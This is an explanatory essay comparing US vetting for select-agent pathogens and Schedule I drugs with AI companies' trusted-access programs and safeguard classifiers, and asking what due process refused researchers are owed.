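# Due process for researchers seeking access to restricted AI capabilities

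## How access is controlled for pathogens, drugs and AI models

AI companies now block some of their strongest models' abilities, mostly in biology and cybersecurity, where the same answer can help a vaccine developer or a weapons maker. A company that wants the vaccine developer as a customer needs a way to tell the two apart. Companies usually do this through an access program, also called trusted access or verification. People apply, the company vets them, and those who pass get abilities that stay blocked for everyone else.

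AI companies that restrict access to their models will turn away some honest researchers. Due process is the legal term for the procedures that a decision-maker owes to a person its decision harms, such as notice, reasons, a chance to respond and an impartial judge. It is hard to say whether a private company owes applicants any such procedures. The US government has faced a version of this question for decades, because it vets researchers who want to possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins or experiment with the most tightly controlled drugs.

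A hypothetical virologist at an American university studies how viruses enter cells. She wants to grow Nipah virus, which has killed between 40% and 75% of the people infected in past outbreaks. She also wants a small supply of LSD, because it binds to a serotonin receptor that the JC virus, which can destroy brain tissue, uses to enter brain cells. She wants an AI model to help her plan both projects. She has to seek access to each of the three from a different organization.

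### Pathogens: the select agent program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to the Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection in Maryland. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because possessing the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on shipping dangerous microbes but did not regulate possession, so a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to tell anyone. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting seventeen others.

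The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 then made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent, which is a pathogen or toxin on an official list. Restricted persons were defined by category, such as fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required everyone who possesses, uses or transfers select agents to register with the government. The list includes the Nipah and Ebola viruses, the anthrax bacterium, ricin, and a number of pathogens that infect crops or livestock. The health department chooses the human pathogens by weighing how badly they harm people, how easily they spread and whether treatments exist.

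The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run the program together. The CDC covers agents that threaten people, and the USDA covers agents that threaten plants or animals. For agents in both groups, such as Nipah virus, a laboratory may register with either agency.

The virologist must apply through her university, which holds the registration. The university appoints a "responsible official" with the authority to enforce the rules on campus, then files an application that lists each agent, each room, each principal investigator and the work they propose. It must have written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and federal inspectors visit before the agency grants a certificate. Meanwhile, everyone who will have access to the virus, including the virologist, sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI for a security risk assessment.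 The FBI searches its databases for the disqualifying facts in the two statutes, such as a felony conviction, and reports to the CDC or the USDA, which decides. The assessment does not cover her competence as a virologist.

Certificates and personal clearances last at most three years. During that time, the university must get approval to add an agent or a room, or to send a sample to another laboratory. Some experiments also need separate permission, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. For Tier 1 agents, which the government ranks as the most dangerous, the university must also assess each person's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards.

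Rules that took effect in January 2025 removed several agents from the federal select agent list, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes the people who handle them. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until the White House had a new policy. A university can therefore hold a valid registration for a virus and still lose the money for a particular experiment on it.

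### Drugs: the Schedule I registration

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the most restrictive, holds drugs such as heroin and LSD that have a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse, but doctors use them. The schedules therefore rank danger only roughly. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because it has a medical use, although it kills far more Americans than LSD does.

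A doctor registered to prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V can do research with them under the same registration, and no federal agency reviews the research plan first. Schedule I research needs a separate registration, based on a written protocol for named substances. By definition, Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, so there is no ordinary medical practice for a doctor's licence to cover, and research is almost the only lawful use. Congress therefore wanted someone to review the research.

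Congress also divided the review of drug researchers between two agencies. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency inside the Justice Department, receives the application and passes it to the Department of Health and Human Services. The health department judges whether the researcher is qualified and whether the protocol has merit, and it consults the Justice Department about safeguards to keep the drugs from being diverted to illegal use. If the health department finds the researcher qualified, the DEA can refuse genuine research only on grounds that Congress listed, such as a false statement in the application or a drug conviction.

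The virologist writes a protocol for her LSD experiment that describes its purpose, her qualifications, the quantity she needs, the procedure, and where and how she will lock up the drug. Many states also require their own licence, and a DEA investigator may inspect the cabinet. Once registered, she orders the drug on a special federal form, accounts for what she uses, and renews her registration every year. If she later wants to study psilocybin, she needs approval for that too. The registration is in her own name and covers one address, whereas the permission to hold Nipah belongs to the university and she works under it.

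Congress loosened the rules for Schedule I research in July 2025. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which mainly keeps fentanyl-like substances in Schedule I permanently, also lets some researchers proceed by sending the DEA a notice. They qualify if certain federal departments fund their work or the Food and Drug Administration has cleared them to run a trial. Marijuana is an exception among Schedule I drugs. Congress created a separate registration process for marijuana researchers in 2022. In 2023 the health department recommended moving the drug to Schedule III, in 2024 the Justice Department proposed the move, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to speed it up.

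### AI models: the filter that comes before the application

Neither of these systems has anything like the safeguard classifier, the control that most AI users meet first. It is an automated filter that blocks or reroutes requests to an AI model that look dangerous. When Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its answers. These classifiers are separate AI systems, and when one flags a request, a less capable model (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8) handles it instead of Fable and the user sees a notice.

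Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average across all users, and the blocks are very unevenly distributed. Someone who uses the model to draft contracts may never see the notice. For a virologist, the figure would have been closer to 100%, because at launch Fable handed over most requests in biology and chemistry.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff build such a filter. They write a set of rules, called a constitution, that separates allowed content from blocked content, and use it to produce examples for training the classifier. They then test whether the classifier flags harmless requests or misses harmful ones. It must also withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick it. Finally, they add a safety margin by having the filter block some requests that are very likely harmless.

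Legitimate work therefore gets held up for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is the margin, which depends on the classifier's precision and which Anthropic could shrink. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules, retrained the biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, mostly on questions such as what a lab result means. The second is dual use, where the request looks the same whoever sends it. People who make a live vaccine must first grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A more precise classifier does not help much here, because the request mostly doesn't show who is asking or why, and anyone can make up a reassuring story. After the August update, Fable still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

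Verifying that someone was a scientist was not enough to get safeguards lifted either. Later that month Anthropic offered 10,000 free and discounted subscriptions to research groups, each under a principal investigator whose position it had verified. Biologists and chemists in these groups still got only the weaker Opus models for their professional work. Verification determined who qualified for a discount. Lifting a safeguard was a separate decision, and Anthropic then had no general process for requesting it.

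Cybersecurity has followed a similar course. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards in its coding tool. One reason is that the public model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits, the code that uses a vulnerability to break in. Requests for penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model.

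The same announcement introduced Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Anthropic offers it only through its access programs. Suppliers of pathogens and drugs can't adapt the same material to different users in this way, because a vial of Nipah virus, for example, is infectious whether or not the person handling it is qualified.

### AI models: the access programs in December 2026

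Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each run one program for cybersecurity and at least one for biology. Anthropic reorganised its cyber program in October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three access tiers, each with its own entry conditions. OpenAI's cyber program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of the Daybreak product line, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. The biology programs include Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and the one described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

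| Program and tier | Who may apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
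| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification | Life science professionals | Professional biology research and development |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Advanced security assessments, specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Biology work on the company's mainline models |

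Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programs look similar but differ greatly for independent researchers. Anthropic includes its strongest Mythos models in every tier, so an independent researcher can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. At OpenAI, individuals can generally get only Blue, though a few hold Red as an exception. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. An organisation needs Red to have those safeguards relaxed, and it needs Red and a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model. Applicants therefore learn more from the list of models in a tier than from the tier's name, and that list changes with every release.

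Both companies also limit ordinary approval to internal work on systems that the applicant owns or has permission to test. Anthropic requires a separate approval for security work on behalf of customers. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an administrator has to enable it and a user of its coding app has to switch it on. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and it warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows.

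The biology programs began with small, chosen groups. In a help page from the summer of 2025, OpenAI described special access for "select institutions" that already had a service agreement, and said that it considered their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. By September 2026 it had a general application form for organisations. Applicants must show who they are, that the person signing has the authority to do so, and that their research purpose fits the institution's mission. Approved organisations may use the models only for the work in their application, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, requires a further application.

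Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program on 17 September 2026, with two levels, Standard Use and High-risk Use. It had designed the program with the US government and enrolled the first participants before the announcement. Participants get biology safeguards suited to professional research, but all other safeguards stay on, so a cleared biologist gets no extra access to cybersecurity capabilities. With the latest release, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to this program and security teams to the cybersecurity program.

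When the virologist asks Fable about viral entry, she gets an answer from Opus. She can apply to Anthropic's life sciences program herself. At OpenAI an organisation has to apply, so unless she has authority to sign for the university, she must find the person who does, much as she depends on the responsible official for access to her virus. She doesn't need DEA clearance to discuss the LSD project with a model, which may well help with the pharmacology and reroute her questions about the virus.

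In each of these programs, the company decides who gets access. No statute sets out who may use Mythos or Daybreak Red, and no agency issues a certificate. The government is still involved, however. It has a part in the biology program, and Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with US officials. What an applicant can later demand depends in large part on how much those officials decide and how much they only advise.

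### A vial in a freezer and a service at a distance

The comparison has one large weakness, which is that pathogens and drugs are physical materials. Once the CDC has let a laboratory have Nipah, it relies on locks, records, inspections and the honesty of the staff. Unlike a drug, a virus can also be grown, so a thief can take a trace too small to show up in an inventory and make more elsewhere. For both pathogens and drugs, the government makes its main decision before the material arrives, and that decision has to be right because getting the material back is slow and may fail.

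A commercial AI model stays on computers that the company or its cloud partners run, and every request passes through them. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse, though it has since made exceptions for some customers. The company can limit a permission to one project or a fixed number of seats and enforce the limit automatically. For instance, if an organisation in Red Team Access exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until the count comes down. Anthropic can also withdraw a whole model. After the June launch, it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its customers and later restored them.

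Any vetting system will sometimes reject legitimate researchers and sometimes approve dangerous people. The second mistake does less harm if the company can monitor a person's requests and cut off access within minutes. This is a reason to admit doubtful applicants on narrow terms, which the CDC can hardly do with a virus. However, cutting off access does not recall what the model has already written, such as a working exploit or a laboratory protocol saved on the user's disk. Close monitoring therefore helps most when causing harm takes many steps and sessions, and least when a single good answer is enough. It does not help with models published for download, because the developer no longer controls them, much as a laboratory no longer controls a vial it has shipped.

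AI companies can withdraw access easily, which also makes it easy to treat researchers badly. To take Nipah away from a university, officials must arrange for its transfer or destruction, and people notice. A company can remove a researcher's access by changing a setting, or its classifier can block individual requests without anyone having made a decision about her. A virologist can look up whether Nipah is a select agent or LSD is a Schedule I drug before she applies to work with them, but she has to ask a question about viral entry to find out whether the classifier will block it.

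## What due process means and whether an AI company owes it

Suppose a virologist applies to Anthropic's life sciences program and the company turns her down without telling her why. She can't use the model, and she can't find out whether somebody made a mistake. Due process addresses the second problem by giving people a fair way to contest a decision, though they may still lose.

In *Some Kind of Hearing*, the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly (1975) listed the elements of a fair hearing in rough order of priority. The list, which Ballotpedia reproduces, begins with an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and a chance to argue against it. Next are the rights to present evidence and call witnesses, to know the opposing evidence, to cross-examine opposing witnesses, to get a decision based only on the evidence presented, and to bring a lawyer. Last, the tribunal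 should keep a record and write down its findings and reasons. Friendly thought that a person should get more of these protections when the harm is graver, and that not every decision requires all of them.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, offers a more realistic model than trials for a company deciding on thousands of applications. Its 2023 draft report, *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing*, covers decisions for which no law requires a formal hearing. It proposes notice, a chance to submit evidence and argument, a neutral decision-maker, a statement of reasons, review within the agency, and an ombuds (an official who handles complaints).

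Procedures like these help when the facts are in dispute. If the staff confuse the virologist with someone who has the same name, or wrongly believe that her university has no biosafety committee, a hearing could correct the mistake. But OpenAI accepts only organisations into its biology program. If she applies in her own name, a hearing can't help her, because nobody disputes that she is an individual. She may object to the rule, but that is a disagreement about policy.

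### When the government owes a hearing

The Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A person who wants a hearing must therefore first show that one of these is at stake, which many people who have lost something important cannot do.

David Roth taught political science at Wisconsin State University-Oshkosh on a one-year appointment that began in 1968. The university told him it would not rehire him and gave no reason. Roth believed administrators were punishing him for criticising them, and he sued for an explanation and a hearing. In *Board of Regents of State Colleges et al. v. Roth* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The majority held that a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit to have a property interest in it, and that wanting or expecting the benefit is not enough.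 Roth's appointment ended on 30 June 1969, and no statute or university rule promised him another. He would have had a better case if the university had accused him of dishonesty or barred him from every state campus, because either could have damaged his liberty to work elsewhere.

A footnote in the same opinion matters more for access programs. It discusses a case from the 1920s, in which the Board of Tax Appeals refused to let a lawyer practise before it, although he belonged to a group that its published rules made eligible. The board had reserved the discretion to refuse anyone, but Chief Justice Taft wrote that the rules gave the lawyer a claim to a fair investigation, notice and a hearing. If a US agency ran an access program and published its conditions, a virologist who met them could make the same argument. An institution's practice can also support such a claim. In *Perry v. Sindermann*,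 decided with *Roth*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a long-serving college teacher without formal tenure try to prove that the college had in effect promised to keep him.

An awkward side effect of these rules is that an agency can avoid owing hearings by promising nothing and keeping its criteria vague. In dissent, Justice Douglas pointed out that a teacher who suspects retaliation but gets no reasons has to sue to find out why. The majority took no position on whether a university would be wise to give reasons.

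Federal agencies also owe a little process to people who fail Roth's test. Open Casebook's *Adjudication* explains that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, requires an agency that denies a person's request to give them prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds.

### Secret evidence and security clearances

William Greene was the general manager of a company that built equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to classified material, and the company dismissed him because it had no other work for him. He had earned $18,000 a year, and he then found work as an architectural draftsman that paid $4,700.

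Officials accused Greene of associating with Communists in the 1940s. He replied that the suspicious acquaintances were friends of his former wife and that his visits to the Russian embassy were sales calls. The hearing board relied on confidential reports he never saw, and its members had not met the informants. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him. Chief Justice Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone and its justification depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence so the person can try to show it is untrue.

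The Court stated the principle strongly in *Greene* but decided the case on narrower grounds. It held that neither the President nor Congress had authorised the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods in this way, and it left open whether they could authorise it.

Warren worried about informants who might be forgetful or malicious. An AI company is more likely to rely on a database match, a log of past requests or a risk score, which an applicant cannot cross-examine. Disclosing this evidence still helps, because the applicant may be the only person who knows that a database match is to somebody else.

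*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) supports the opposite conclusion. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him the security clearance he needed to keep his job, citing convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, older convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the refusal was justified. Justice Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". He reasoned that a clearance is a prediction of what a person might do, including under pressure from others, and that officials in doubt should refuse it.

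This reasoning fits dangerous AI capabilities fairly well. A company that vets a virologist is also predicting conduct, and one bad prediction could do far more harm than many unnecessary refusals. But people who cite *Egan* to support unlimited discretion tend to leave out the procedures the Navy gave Egan. He received the reasons for the proposed refusal, could inspect the relevant evidence and reply to it, got a written decision, and could appeal to a board within the personnel security system. He also remained on full pay until his removal. A refused applicant to an AI access program would probably get less.

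The scope of the *Egan* ruling is also disputed. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, prepared for the Law Library of Congress, Louis Fisher (2009) wrote that the case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute, and that the Court strayed into presidential power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes continuing confusion over whether courts may review a clearance denial that the applicant says was discriminatory.

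### How much procedure is worth having

George Eldridge received disability benefits, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain, until officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court had required one for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on while they wait. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to disability benefits. Justice Powell's opinion weighs three factors:

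1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost largely because disability decisions rest on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. The agency also gave claimants its reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to the file and a chance to reply, and it paid back benefits to those who later won. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the wait had led lenders to foreclose on the family's home and repossess the furniture, leaving the Eldridges sleeping in one bed.

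The three factors can be written as an inequality, and Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* offers an interactive version. An extra procedure is worth having if

*e* × *L* > *C*

where *e* is the share of cases in which it corrects a mistake, *L* is the loss that each mistake causes, and *C* is the cost of the procedure per case.

Suppose an access program spends $300 to hear each appeal, 4% of appeals correct a wrongful refusal, and each wrongful refusal costs the researcher $20,000 in lost work. The average appeal then saves 0.04 × $20,000 = $800, well above its cost.

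Suppose that each appeal also carries a one-in-a-million chance of admitting someone who goes on to do $1 billion of harm that would not otherwise have happened. This adds $1,000 of expected harm per appeal and raises the total cost to $1,300, so the appeal is no longer worth having.

Making the appeal cheaper would not justify it, because the expected harm alone exceeds the $800 gain. Only 4% of appeals correct a refusal, so a one-in-a-million chance of the worst harm per appeal becomes one in 40,000 per corrected refusal. That is $25,000 of expected harm for every $20,000 of benefit. The company has to make reversals safer. It could spend $2,000 on a further check whenever a reviewer proposes to reverse a refusal, which adds $80 to the average cost of an appeal. It could also let a successful appeal open a narrower permission, with closer monitoring. The table assumes that the further check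 catches three-quarters of the dangerous applicants and none of the honest ones, and that the narrower permission is worth three-quarters as much to the researcher and limits the worst harm to $100 million.

| Average per appeal | Gain | Cost of procedure | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dangerous applicants | $800 | $300 | $0 | +$500 |
| Counting dangerous applicants | $800 | $300 | $1,000 | −$500 |
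| Further check before each reversal | $800 | $380 | $250 | +$170 |
| Reversal opens a narrower permission | $600 | $300 | $100 | +$200 |

These numbers are invented, and the one that decides the result is the hardest to estimate. If the chance of a disastrous admission were one in three million, the simple appeal would be worth having after all. A company could hear 10,000 appeals without a disaster and still not know which figure was right. Powell wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", but for the most dangerous capabilities the rare exceptions largely determine whether an appeal is worth having.

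Malware analysis for defenders carries much less risk than exploit development, so a company can offer quick and generous appeals in its lower tiers. Some procedures, such as explaining a refusal, also don't grant access to anyone. If a company tells a virologist that her university did not answer an email, she still can't use the model, but she may get the university to reply, and the company can then decide with better information.

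*Mathews* also shows why statistics on appeals can mislead. The parties cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence during the review process, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision had been careless. An AI company that published its reversal rate would need to explain which decisions it counted and whether researchers could add new evidence on appeal.

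### When software makes the decision

A classifier may also block the virologist's question before she has applied for anything. Lawyers were uneasy about automated decisions long before AI models. *Fair Hearing in Historical Perspective* (1979), an article in the *San Diego Law Review*, calls "the complete and irreversible triumph of the computer" a worse prospect than nuclear war and connects that fear with Friendly's essay.

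Danielle Citron, a law professor, made this worry more precise in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Government agencies were using software to decide who got benefits, and programmers sometimes changed the rules by accident when translating them into code. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules. The public had no notice of these rules and no chance to object to them, and the people they harmed often could not find out how the system had reached its result. Citron proposed that agencies make their software keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain why they relied on the software.

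She also argued that applying *Mathews* one case at a time undervalues challenges to software. Hiring an expert to examine the code may look too expensive for one claimant, but the same work can correct the result for everyone the faulty rule affects. Likewise, if one microbiologist's complaint reveals that a safeguard classifier is blocking questions about routine lab results, the company can fix it for thousands of others. If the blocked requests are dual-use, however, loosening the classifier for everyone increases the danger as well as the benefit.

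Later writers have disagreed about the remedy. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubted that people should have a general right to a human decision-maker, since humans also make mistakes and hold prejudices, and preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That may be the more useful right for researchers whose requests are screened by a classifier, because a human reviewer who knows no virology could easily do worse than a well-tested filter. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Frank Pasquale extended her argument to private companies that produce credit scores and similar ratings. They called for new law because the Constitution does not require credit bureaus to hold hearings.

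### Why the Constitution mostly does not reach AI companies

With few exceptions, the Constitution restrains only the government. Courts therefore ask whether a private body is a "state actor", and they rarely find that it is.

New York City chose a private nonprofit, MNN, to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. MNN broadcast a film by two producers that criticised it, and after further disputes suspended them from its services. The producers sued, claiming that MNN had violated their freedom of speech. In *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind MNN because it was a private actor. According to the summary in Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a company does not become a state actor because it has a government licence, contract or monopoly, or because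 it is extensively regulated. The ACLU's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* warns that under such a rule a government could privatise a program, dictate how the private operator runs it, and avoid constitutional limits.

The majority gave three examples of how a private body can become a state actor. It may perform a function that has traditionally belonged exclusively to the state, the government may compel it to act, or it may act jointly with the government.

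Companies that sell chemicals or synthetic DNA screen their buyers, so choosing customers is not an exclusive function of the state, even when the product is dangerous. Compulsion is a more promising argument. If an agency ordered a company to refuse a particular person, she could argue that the government had refused her. A formal directive, such as the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2026, raises this issue more clearly than informal advice does. Joint action is the most likely argument in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, where US officials take part in reviewing applications. If the officials only share information and Anthropic's staff decide, a court would probably treat the refusal as private. If the officials have a veto, the applicant has a much better case.

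She might do better to sue the officials. Greene's employer dismissed him, but he sued the heads of the armed services because the Navy's decision had left the company no choice. Either way, she would need a protected interest under *Roth*, and the government would surely cite *Egan*.

Government pressure on a company can be unlawful even if the company remains a private actor. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed the New York agency that regulates insurers, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. Justice Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views they dislike (Reason's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reprints much of the opinion). She drew on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which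 a Rhode Island commission had pressured book distributors, as the Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts. Officials may still try to persuade, but the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) notes that courts must draw fine lines between persuasion and coercion.

*Vullo* would protect a virologist whom officials wanted to cut off because she had criticised the government's pandemic policy. It would do little for a virologist they wrongly suspected of planning an attack, because that suspicion has nothing to do with her opinions. The claim is also against the official and gives the applicant no right to a hearing from the company. Although the NRA won on the principle, the federal appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025 and gave Vullo the immunity that protects officials when the law was not clear at the time (see the references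 in Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

Ordinary law still limits what a company may do. For example, federal civil rights law forbids a company to refuse a contract because of the applicant's race, and a company that promises an appeal in its terms of service may have to provide one. But no general rule of US law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to tell applicants why they were refused.

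### The argument for fair process without a legal duty

A company may still have a moral obligation. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People whose decisions can seriously harm others, and who base those decisions on facts about them, should take reasonable steps to get the facts right.
2. A wrongful refusal can seriously harm a legitimate researcher, as well as people who would have benefited from her work.
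3. Company staff will sometimes get the facts wrong, and the applicant often has the information that would show it.
4. Notice, reasons and a chance to reply would correct many of these mistakes for less than the mistakes cost.
5. The company should therefore provide them.

None of these premises requires the decision-maker to be a government. In *Fair Hearing*, Stephen Yeazell (1986) observed that many institutions had already adopted, without legal compulsion, the idea that people about to be harmed by a decision have a right to know why and to respond. In 1915 the American Association of University Professors asked universities, including private ones, to give professors written charges and a trial by colleagues before dismissing them. In the 1970s Congress required lenders to give rejected credit applicants the specific reasons.

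The argument is weakest on harm and cost, which both vary a great deal. A hobbyist who can't use the strongest model for a weekend project loses little, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on it may lose a year. The cost premise fails for some appeals, as the billion-dollar example shows. The argument therefore supports giving notice and correcting factual errors more firmly than it supports a broad power to reverse refusals at the top tier.

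A company is also badly placed to strike the balance by itself. It pays the $300 for the appeal, while the researcher bears most of the $20,000 loss. Staff who want to keep their jobs will tend to refuse applicants, because journalists and prosecutors will ask who approved the account if an approved user causes a disaster, while a wrongly refused virologist is unlikely to make the news.

Defenders of the companies can appeal to freedom of contract. A business may generally choose its customers, and the majority in *Halleck* valued the line between public and private because it protects individual liberty. This is a good objection to making companies admit people, but a weaker one to asking them for reasons, since a company that gives reasons can still refuse. A company that publishes conditions and invites applications has also encouraged people to spend time applying, and perhaps to plan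 research around the result, which is a reason to deal with them honestly even if no court would enforce it. The burden matters for a small developer, which might reasonably offer a short explanation and one reply by email.

Another objection is that a refused researcher can go to a competitor. The Court made a similar point about Roth, who remained as free as before to seek another job. Competition reduces the harm of a refusal, but less so when competitors have the same rule. Both companies largely reserve their penetration-testing tiers for organisations, so an independent tester refused by one will probably be refused by the other. If companies began to share lists of refused applicants, a single mistake could shut a person out everywhere. The Court said in *Roth* that this kind of exclusion would have made it "a different case". Congress also required lenders to give reasons for their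 refusals, even though lenders compete with one another.

The hardest objection is that explaining refusals can help attackers. Someone planning an attack can use the reasons to correct the application and try again, perhaps under another name. Explanations may also teach other attackers what the company checks. Some accountability is possible without disclosing the rules. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) showed that cryptographic methods can let an organisation prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule. Such a proof would reassure the virologist that the company had not singled her out, but it would not tell her that the company had the wrong birth date for her.

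Much of what a company would need to tell her is useless to an attacker. If she learns that the university failed to confirm her employment, she can fix that, while an impostor would learn only that the company checks employment, which anyone would guess. But a company has good reason not to reveal how it detects fraud, such as how it matched an application to a network of stolen identities. An honest applicant matched by mistake must then, much like Greene, answer evidence she has not seen.

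## Eligibility by fixed rule and by judgement

Congress has set eligibility for restricted materials in two ways. For select agents, it listed the kinds of people who may not have them, and the FBI checks applicants against that list. For controlled drugs, it told officials to weigh several factors and decide whether registering the applicant would be in the public interest. AI companies combine the two approaches.

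### The list for pathogens

Section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title defines a restricted person as anyone who

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully
- is in the United States illegally
- has a legal finding of serious mental illness or incapacity, or a commitment to a mental institution
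- is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism and not a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one

Officials can apply most of these categories from records alone, without deciding whether the applicant is dangerous. The conviction category depends on the maximum sentence the law allows for the crime, not the sentence the judge imposed. A virologist who got probation for tax evasion twenty years ago therefore can't work with Nipah virus, while nothing on the list disqualifies a colleague who is deep in debt and angry at the government.

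Nationality works just as bluntly. An Iranian citizen on a work visa fails however good her references are, even if she left Iran to get away from its government. If she gets a green card she passes, although nothing else about her has changed. (The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on AI models, which barred foreign nationals, drew a similar line.)

Such a rigid rule still has advantages for applicants. The virologist can read it before she plans a project, and an official who dislikes her politics can't use it against her. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), the FBI staff who run the checks have little discretion because the criteria are so specific. Powerful applicants get no special treatment either. In 2003 the Defense Department asked the FBI to exempt 400 of its own staff who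 already held security clearances, and the FBI refused, citing a legal opinion that the statute didn't allow the exemption.

The same rigidity produces some odd results. Someone with an old felony conviction can get a refusal reversed by persuading a state to expunge the record, even though expungement doesn't change the risk she poses.

Officials have some discretion beyond the list. The regulation in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* requires the government to refuse restricted persons. It also allows the government to refuse an applicant whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being a foreign agent. A further, very open-ended ground allows the government to refuse anyone if it decides that this is necessary to protect public health and safety.

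The FBI began these checks in April 2003. The table compares the inspector general's figures for the first 21 months with those in the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024.

| | April 2003 to December 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 11,830 | 4,210 |
| Restricted persons refused | 72 | 18 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Refused for a conviction | 53 | 6 |
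| Refused for being in the country illegally | 7 | 7 |
| Refused for unlawful drug use | 3 | 3 |

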